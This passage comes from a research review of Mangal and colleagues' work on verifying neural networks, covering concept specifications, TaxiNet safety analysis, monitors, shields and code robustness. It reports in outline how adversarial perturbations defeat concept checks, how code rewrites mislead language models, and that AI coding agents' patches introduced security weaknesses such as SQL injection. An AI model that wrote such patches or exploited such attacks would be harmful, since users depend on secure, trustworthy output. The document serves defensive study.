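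Con_spec relied on a second network for the meaning of every concept. This is hard to reconcile with the position paper that Mangal and Păsăreanu also co-wrote a year earlier, in 2023. In that paper, Mangal and colleagues called a certificate "always unsound" if it relies on a second network to judge semantic similarity, because an attacker might fool both networks.

The two positions do not strictly contradict each other. Con_spec compares named concepts without trying to define when two images mean the same thing, and its proofs about vectors are valid whether or not CLIP is reliable. But reading such a proof as a statement about wheels requires trusting CLIP and the map, and the 2023 objection applies to that step.

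Later evidence supports the objection. In *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025), Hu, Gopinath and colleagues, including Mangal, attacked the same ResNet18 with small perturbations. Among attacked images that the model wrongly classified as trucks, most of the predicates expected of trucks held. This happens because the prediction and the concept strengths both come from the same embedding, so an attack that distorts it can change both together. A specification such as "if truck, then wheels > ears" can therefore hold for an attacked picture of a cat.

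Other researchers were more hopeful about formalising similarity. *When to Trust AI* (2023) called for certification methods that treat similarity measures, such as cosine similarity between word embeddings, as "first class citizens". Con_spec shows that a verifier can handle such a measure. The proof cannot establish whether the measure matches what people mean, which is an empirical question.

### Concepts as a debugging tool

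Hu and colleagues used the same concepts, classifier and map for statistics instead of proofs. For a group of images, they computed how often each of the 324 possible comparisons between two concepts held, and displayed the results as a heatmap. Comparing heatmaps for correct and incorrect predictions suggests which concepts a model handles badly. For trucks, the differences suggested problems with wheels and text, though the comparison included only 22 misclassified images.

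They also tried to identify which part of ResNet18 caused its errors, using CLIP as the reference. If CLIP's head gave the right class for CLIP's own embedding but a different class for the mapped ResNet18 embedding, they attributed the error to ResNet18's encoder. If it gave the right class for both, they attributed the error to ResNet18's head. Of the 163 test images that ResNet18 misclassified, CLIP classified 145 correctly. They attributed ResNet18's errors on 61 of those images to its encoder and on the other 84 to its head.

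The photograph of the plane would count as an encoder error under this rule, whereas the 2024 paper used it as evidence of an imperfect map. The mismatch alone doesn't show which is at fault, so the team tested the method by damaging known parts of the network. When they randomised some weights in the encoder, the method attributed 4,271 errors to the encoder and 405 to the head. When they damaged the head, it attributed 101 to the encoder and 4,571 to the head. But when they damaged only one late block of the encoder, it wrongly attributed 3,064 of 4,247 errors to the head. The method works for crude damage but is unreliable for faults deep inside the encoder.

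Finally, the team built a run-time check. It compares the concept pattern of a new image with typical patterns for good and bad inputs, and flags the image if it looks more like the bad ones. These are the overall results:

| Problem to detect | Bad inputs flagged | Good inputs passed |
|---|---|---|
| PGD attack, ℓ∞ | 67.8% | 79.2% |
| FAB attack, ℓ∞ | 68.3% | 95.0% |
| FGSM attack, ℓ∞ | 74.0% | 94.3% |
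| Mixture of attacks | 63.1% | 84.7% |
| PGD attack, ℓ₂ | 9.7% | 91.7% |
| Ordinary misclassification | 16.3% | 95.1% |

PGD, FAB and FGSM are standard algorithms for finding adversarial examples. The low figure for the ℓ₂ attack matters little, because that attack rarely fooled the classifier. The figure for ordinary misclassifications is more troubling, because the paper reports it inconsistently. The introduction gives a detection accuracy of about 80% for both adversarial inputs and misclassifications, but the results table gives a total of 16.3% for misclassifications. The same table lists rates of 50% to 100% for the individual classes, so no average of them can be 16.3%. The class figures are weak evidence in any case, because the test set contained only about 40 misclassified images. For horses, the check also flagged 92% of the correct predictions.

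According to the paper, the approach depends on the choice of vision-language model. The version of CLIP used was only 14.8% accurate on images with altered brightness, which makes it a poor reference for photographs taken in varying light.

### Testing an account of how a network works

All of this work assumes that researchers have correctly identified what a network's internal values stand for, and they can be wrong. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined a neuron in ResNet18 whose most activating images suggested two concepts. Images of "curly dense coat" activated the neuron at a rate of 0.98, but images of "small round beards" did so at a rate of only 0.26, so the second label was probably wrong.

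*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) proposed a stricter test for a more ambitious kind of claim, the mechanistic interpretation, which is a human-readable program meant to describe the computation inside a network. In his research statement, Mangal had called the field of mechanistic interpretability young and its methods "fairly ad-hoc". The team borrowed from abstract interpretation, which analyses software by replacing exact values with simpler descriptions.

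They divide the network t and the program h into the same number of steps. An abstraction function αᵢ translates the network's values after step i into the program's symbols, and a concretisation function γᵢ translates symbols back into network values. Write t≤ᵢ for the network's first i steps, t>ᵢ for the remaining steps, and h≤ᵢ for the program's first i steps. Each of four axioms must hold at every step with probability at least 1 − ε over the input distribution:

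- Prefix equivalence: αᵢ(t≤ᵢ(x)) = h≤ᵢ(α₀(x)). After i steps, the network and the program have reached the same result.
- Component equivalence: αᵢ(t≤ᵢ(x)) = hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(t≤ᵢ₋₁(x))). Starting from the network's actual state, step i of the program gives the same result as step i of the network.
- Prefix replaceability: t(x) = t>ᵢ(γᵢ(h≤ᵢ(α₀(x)))). Replacing the network's first i steps with the program's does not change the final output.
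- Component replaceability: t(x) = t>ᵢ(γᵢ(hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(t≤ᵢ₋₁(x))))). Replacing only step i does not change the final output.

The prefix axioms are necessary because errors can accumulate. If each of ten steps is wrong on a different 5% of inputs, the whole program may be wrong on half of all inputs. Researchers estimate ε by counting failures on test inputs, so the result is a statistical bound rather than a proof.

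The team's main example was a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, trained on 2-SAT. The task in 2-SAT is to decide whether a formula such as "(a or b) and (b or not c)" can be made true by some choice of true and false for its variables. On formulas with ten clauses and at most five variables, the network reached 99.76% accuracy. The team concluded that its first block converts the formula into a list of clauses. In the second block, 34 neurons test the formula under different choices of truth values (at most 32 are possible), and the network outputs "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is strongly active.

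The first step matched the network on every test formula, if "a or b" and "b or a" counted as the same clause. For the 34 neurons, the team compared two descriptions. In the simple one, a neuron becomes active if any of a certain set of truth assignments satisfies the formula. The detailed one uses decision trees, because some satisfying assignments make a neuron less active. The simple description got the neurons' state wrong on up to 30.9% of formulas, against 18.2% for the detailed one. Yet the simple description did better when each replaced that part of the network, changing the final answer on at most 0.29% of formulas, against up to 1.28% for the detailed one.

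The result of such a test still depends on what the researcher counts as equal. The team also checked a published interpretation of a network that adds numbers modulo 113. The interpretation agreed perfectly with the network when they treated intermediate values as equal if they had the same effect on later steps. When they instead rounded the values at one step to one decimal place, the agreement disappeared (ε = 1). Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and say that their axioms may not be sufficient in all cases. Both example networks were also tiny and had exactly defined tasks. For ResNet18 and CLIP, the 2024 study had tested only whether the concept strengths fitted the classes, not whether putting the concepts back into the network would reproduce its answers.

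### The case for specification languages

Con_spec was one of several attempts to improve how people write requirements. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues argued in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) that verification research had concentrated on algorithms and neglected specification languages. The standard format, VNN-LIB, has no formally defined meaning. It cannot express properties of hidden neurons, and it needs a couple of thousand lines to state local robustness for one small image. Newer languages such as Vehicle and CAISAR can state the same property in a few lines and apply it to a whole dataset.

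Cordeiro and colleagues faced the same problem as Mangal's team did in choosing B, because in most cases nobody has a precise definition of the inputs a network will meet. They also described an "embedding gap" between the terms in which people state requirements, such as speed or stopping distance, and the vectors that a network processes. Vehicle lets users write the conversion between the two as part of the specification, and then translates the requirement for a verifier. That works when the conversion is a known formula, such as rescaling a speed. No such formula exists for "wheels", so Con_spec has to use a conversion learned from data.

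## Proofs about whole systems and about code, 2022 to 2026

A requirement for a whole machine can often be written without terms like "wheels". Boeing gave Mangal and his colleagues two safety properties for its experimental system that steers aircraft along taxiways by camera. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line, and its heading must stay within 35 degrees of the line's direction. Both properties concern the aircraft's position and can be written without reference to pixels. The matching requirement for the network that processes the camera images would be that it identifies the aircraft's position correctly. Writing that down would require defining which images show which position, in any light and weather.

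Mangal writes in his research statement that the logical specifications networks lack are "more readily available" for a system that contains a network. The difficulty then shifts from specifying the system to modelling it. A proof about the aircraft needs a model of everything that affects its movement, including the camera and the network. Mangal and his co-authors used abstraction, replacing the parts that are too complex to analyse with a simpler model.

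### The taxiing system

The network is TaxiNet, which Mangal and his colleagues had also used to learn rules over neurons. It has 24 layers and uses each picture to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle of its heading. A controller uses the estimates to decide whether to go straight, turn left or turn right. The system is closed-loop, meaning that each movement of the aircraft changes what the camera sees next. A single wrong estimate may do no harm if the next one is right, but several in a row may take the aircraft off the taxiway. Accuracy on individual test images does not show how often that happens.

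The team modelled the controller and the aircraft with a few discrete positions and headings. If the network's estimates were always right, the modelled aircraft would never violate either property, so any violation must come from errors in perception.

### Replacing the network with probabilities

In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues replaced the camera and the network with a table of probabilities. They ran TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled images from Boeing and counted how often it gave each estimate for each true state. Developers call such a table of counts a confusion matrix and routinely make one to evaluate a classifier. These are the results for heading, as shares of each row:

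| True heading | Images | Estimated left | Estimated straight | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,101 | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 7,035 | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 1,972 | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

Replacing the network with these probabilities turns the whole system into a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. The model checker PRISM can then compute the probability that the aircraft violates a property within a given number of steps. The size of the table depends on the number of possible estimates, not the size of the network, so the method also works for very large networks.

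A much simpler example than Boeing's aircraft illustrates the calculation. Suppose an aircraft on a taxiway is either centred or near the edge. When it is centred, the network is wrong on 10% of images, and each error moves the aircraft near the edge. When it is near the edge, the network is right on 80% of images, which returns the aircraft to the centre, and wrong on 20%, which takes it off the taxiway. Starting from the centre, the probability of leaving the taxiway within two steps is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. The aircraft can also stay centred for one step and leave on the third, which adds 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.018, so the probability of leaving within three steps is 0.038.

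PRISM took less than 0.1 seconds to analyse 30 steps of the real model. The team also tried adding a run-time check that uses rules over neuron values to pick out images TaxiNet tends to get wrong. If an image fails the check, the system takes another, and after ten failures in a row it stops. The team could not use Mangal's preferred check, a certifier for local robustness, because the available tools did not suit TaxiNet's design and they had no access to its training data. The rules rejected 18% of the images. On the rest, accuracy rose from 70% to 76% for heading and from 62% to 66% for position, and the computed probability of violating either property fell.

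The computed probability of stopping was on the order of one in a million over four steps. But the model assumes each new picture has an independent 18% chance of rejection. In fog or glare, ten pictures in a row could be rejected for the same reason.

The probabilities in the table are estimates from a sample. In the illustrative example, if the 20% came from 100 images, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 13% to 29%, and the two-step result could lie anywhere between 0.013 and 0.029. Păsăreanu and colleagues used the tool FACT to carry this uncertainty through to the final result. FACT was much slower than PRISM and could not analyze more than four steps within two hours. To get that far, the team left out every transition they had never observed, such as TaxiNet mistaking a left heading for a right one. A count of zero in 2,101 images is still compatible with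 a true error rate of up to about 0.14%. Leaving these transitions out made very little difference in the one case where the team could compare the two versions.

The guarantee depends on the model of the aircraft. It also depends on the authors' stated assumptions that the images are independent samples representing what the camera will see and that their distribution does not change over time.

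The same abstraction also lets an algorithm build a safe controller instead of checking an existing one. Mangal writes that he has worked on such controllers for keeping drivers alert in partly automated cars and for preventing collisions between service robots.

### Deriving what the network must do

A second paper from 2023 required no data about the network. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, assumed that its estimates could be arbitrarily wrong and asked which sequences of estimates would still keep the aircraft safe. Their algorithm works as follows:

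1. It combines the models of the controller and the aircraft, and lets the estimates take any value at any time.
2. It marks as unsafe every state from which the aircraft could reach an error before another estimate can prevent it.
3. It groups the states that an observer of the estimates could not tell apart. If one state in a group is unsafe, the whole group counts as unsafe.
4. It removes the unsafe groups. The result is a small automaton that accepts a sequence of estimates only if the sequence guarantees safety.

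In the coarsest version, the aircraft can be left of the line, on it or right of it, and can head left, straight or right. It starts on the line, heading straight. Suppose an estimate makes the controller turn right, so that the aircraft is now right of the line and heading right. Turning right again or going straight would be an error, so the next estimate must cause a left turn. Three of the nine possible estimates do so: the correct one, "right of the line, heading right", and two incorrect but harmless ones, "right of the line, heading straight" and "on the line, heading right".

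The method turns a requirement for the system into one for the network. In this position, TaxiNet only has to give one of three answers, whether or not that answer is correct. According to the paper, Boeing was using such conditions to help work out its requirements for the network. Developers can use labelled images to test whether the network meets these conditions, but proving that it does would again require a model of every image the camera could take.

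The team therefore used the automaton as a run-time monitor, which stops the system as soon as the estimates leave the permitted sequences. The monitor stays small even when the network has many possible outputs:

| Possible estimates | States in the model of controller and aircraft | States in the monitor | Time to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 99 | 7 | 0.08 seconds |
| 93 | 8,919 | 91 | 0.4 seconds |
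| 303 | 92,709 | 301 | 82 seconds |

Păsăreanu and colleagues call their condition the weakest because a network satisfies it exactly when the system is safe with that network. This equivalence holds for the version that refers to both the estimates and the aircraft's true position. A deployed system does not have the true position, so the monitor uses a version with only the estimates, which can be stricter and for some systems may permit nothing.

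The guarantee involves no probabilities and makes no assumption about the images, so it holds even if somebody tampers with the camera's view. It does assume that the models of the controller and the aircraft are accurate and that stopping is safe. It relies heavily on the aircraft model, in which every command has exactly one outcome and the starting position is fixed. The monitor can therefore in effect work out the aircraft's position from the commands alone, but wind or a slipping wheel would make that calculation wrong.

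The monitor also reduces the system's availability. For both versions of TaxiNet that the team analysed, the probability that the monitor intervenes approaches 1 as the run gets longer, though more slowly for the more accurate version.

### Changing light

The probabilistic analysis had assumed that conditions stay the same, but TaxiNet's accuracy depends heavily on lighting. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025), Watson, Alur, Mangal and colleagues split Boeing's images by lighting and found that TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly on 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones.

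They made a separate probability table for each condition and defined a scenario as a fixed number of steps under one condition. For each scenario, they computed a matrix A and a vector b. An entry of b gives the probability of an error from one starting state, and A gives the probabilities of ending in each of the safe states. If one scenario follows another, the pair has

A = A₁A₂ and b = b₁ + A₁b₂.

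The formula for b adds the probability of an error in the first scenario to the probability of completing the first without an error and then having one in the second. Computing the summaries took about 80 seconds for TaxiNet. Once computed, they can be combined in any order in almost no time.

The table gives the worst-case probability of an error over two scenarios of 20 steps each. "Pooled" is the older method, which uses one probability table for all images. Each column describes where the aircraft starts with at least 90% probability.

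| Lighting | Start: centred and straight | Start: far right |
|---|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% | 21.5% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% | 45.2% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% | 45.5% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% | 61.3% |
| Pooled | 30.7% | 39.9% |

For a centred start, the pooled analysis overstates the risk in good light by a factor of ten and understates it in the dark by almost half. A developer who relied on it would not learn that the system is far safer in good light.

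Nobody knows in advance how the light will change, so Watson and colleagues also proved a rule for arbitrary sequences. Suppose that, whenever the aircraft's starting distribution meets a condition φ, each scenario leads to an error with probability at most ε, and that φ still holds afterwards if there was no error. Then k scenarios in any order lead to an error with probability at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

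For bright scenarios alone, the team could use ε = 0.01, which gives a bound of 4.9% after five scenarios. For any mixture of bright and dark scenarios, they used ε = 0.306, which raises that bound to 84%. The rule is sound, but its bound is informative only if every scenario is fairly safe.

A second case study, on a simulated model of a small racing car, showed a similar contrast. The worst-case probability of an error was 6.9% on a track with four right turns and 33.8% on one with four left turns. The authors advise taking the high error probabilities "with a grain of salt" because the models are simple abstractions of real systems. The results are more useful for comparing conditions than for estimating risk. An expert must also name the conditions beforehand, and the method handles sudden switches between them but not a gradual change such as dusk.

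### Shields

In more recent work, Mangal has tried to keep a system running by restricting its actions instead of stopping it at the first bad estimate. A shield removes unsafe actions before the controller chooses one. Most shields assume that the system knows its true state. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025), on which Mangal was corresponding author, combines a shield with conformal prediction, a statistical method that makes a network output a set of possible states instead of a single one. The method uses images with known states to determine how large the sets must be to contain the true state with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The shield then allows an action only if it is safe in every state in the set.

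For example, suppose the set contains "centred" and "at the left edge". All three actions are safe in the centre, but turning left is unsafe at the left edge, so the shield allows only going straight and turning right. If the set also contains a state where only a left turn is safe, the shield allows no action and the system is stuck.

The team proved a theorem for systems with perfect perception. Let σ(s, a) be the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps if the system takes action a in state s and then acts as safely as possible. If the shield allows only actions with σ(s, a) ≤ λ, the system starts in a safe state and it never gets stuck, then the probability of reaching an unsafe state within m steps is at most

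1 − (1 − λ)ᵐ.

Earlier shields compared each action with the safest one available. That comparison gives no such guarantee, because even the safest action may be dangerous. But the new bound is loose. With λ = 0.1, the strictest value in the experiments, it reaches 96% after 30 steps. To keep it below 5%, λ would have to be under 0.002.

There is no corresponding theorem yet for a system that relies on a network. The abstract describes the shield as "resulting in local safety", but the body of the paper leaves the proof to future work. The obstacle is that conformal prediction assumes new images come from the same distribution as those used to set it up, and a shield changes where the vehicle goes and therefore which images its camera takes. Scarbro and colleagues suggest collecting new images with the shield in place and repeating the set-up, but they have not shown that this works.

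Their evidence is therefore experimental. They trained a network on simulated images from a small wheeled robot that stood in for the aircraft, and analysed runs of up to 30 steps. Failure was generally less likely with conformal prediction than with a shield that used only the network's single best estimate. When the prediction sets had to contain the true state with 95% probability, the robot also completed more runs. At 99% and 99.5%, the sets grew so large that the robot often got stuck, and it completed fewer runs than without conformal prediction.

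Mangal also co-wrote a 2025 paper with Felipe Toledo, Sebastian Elbaum and others on using vision-language models to monitor the safety of autonomous driving systems. Results in *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (October 2026) suggest that such models need calibration before they can do this. In a driving simulator, the paper's monitor flagged 89.6% of unsafe cases when built on Qwen and 88.4% when built on Cosmos. On their own, Qwen flagged 4.6% and Cosmos 39.1%. As with the shield, the data did not meet the conditions for a formal guarantee, because frames from the same drive resemble one another and the test scenarios differed from those used for calibration.

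### Code

Unlike images, programs have an agreed definition of equivalence, which is that they behave the same on every input. Mangal's research statement relies on this definition in describing a project that tested whether language models, including GPT-4 and Claude, can still suggest a suitable name for a function after an attacker rewrites its code without changing what it does. According to the initial results, the models of the time were highly susceptible to these rewrites.

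But code also allows a defence that images do not. Mangal notes that static analysis, which examines a program without running it, can transform equivalent code into one canonical form. For example, a tool can replace all variable names with standard ones, so that the model receives the same text whatever names the attacker chose. No tool can do this for every pair of equivalent programs, because deciding equivalence is impossible in general, so the defence covers only the kinds of rewriting that its designers anticipated. Mangal reported that such defences can be effective. According to his curriculum vitae, he, Păsăreanu and Limin Jia received a $75,000 grant in 2023 to study how language models can defend themselves against attacks on coding tasks.

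A formal meaning for code does not specify what the code should do. Developers often accept a patch because it fixes the reported fault and passes the tests, but these checks are only a partial specification. *How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?* (2025) examined patches that AI agents wrote for real software projects, and counted a security weakness only if at least two of three analysis tools agreed on it. By that measure, patches from an agent called OpenHands contained 195 weaknesses. One patch could resolve the original problem but opened the program to SQL injection, an attack in which a user's input runs as a database command. The tools were also hard to rely on, since only 54 of the 1,057 alerts they raised about another agent, SWE-agent, met the same standard of agreement.

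### Where the methods stop

One of the limits Mangal lists for his system-level work is that safety specifications are "non-obvious" for systems in social settings, such as recommendation systems, healthcare, judicial decision-making and finance. This qualifies his claim that whole systems are easier to specify than networks. The claim holds for taxiing because people agree that an aircraft should stay on the taxiway and can measure whether it did. But people disagree about what a system that advises judges should achieve, and a court often cannot find out whether a different decision would have been better.

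His methods also assume that a system moves in discrete steps between a limited number of states, but many systems need continuous motion to be modelled faithfully. The probabilistic taxiing model divides the 16 metres of permitted positions into five bands of 3.2 metres, and a single turn can move the aircraft from one band to the next, whereas a real aircraft drifts gradually. Autonomous cars present a further problem because they have layers of control, with separate components for planning the route, deciding how to behave in traffic, planning the movement, and operating the steering and brakes. Mangal wrote that such systems were beyond the techniques he had developed so far.

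He argues that a fully formal proof of safety is at least possible in theory for traditional software, but that systems with neural networks need a different kind of argument because the networks are opaque and lack specifications. He wants to develop the foundations of arguments that "fuse formal proofs with empirical evidence". The probabilistic taxiing analysis already has this form. PRISM's result about the Markov chain is mathematical, while the evidence that the chain describes TaxiNet is a set of 11,108 images. Confidence intervals can account for the limited number of images, but not for the possibility that the images were taken in weather or light that differs from what the aircraft will meet.
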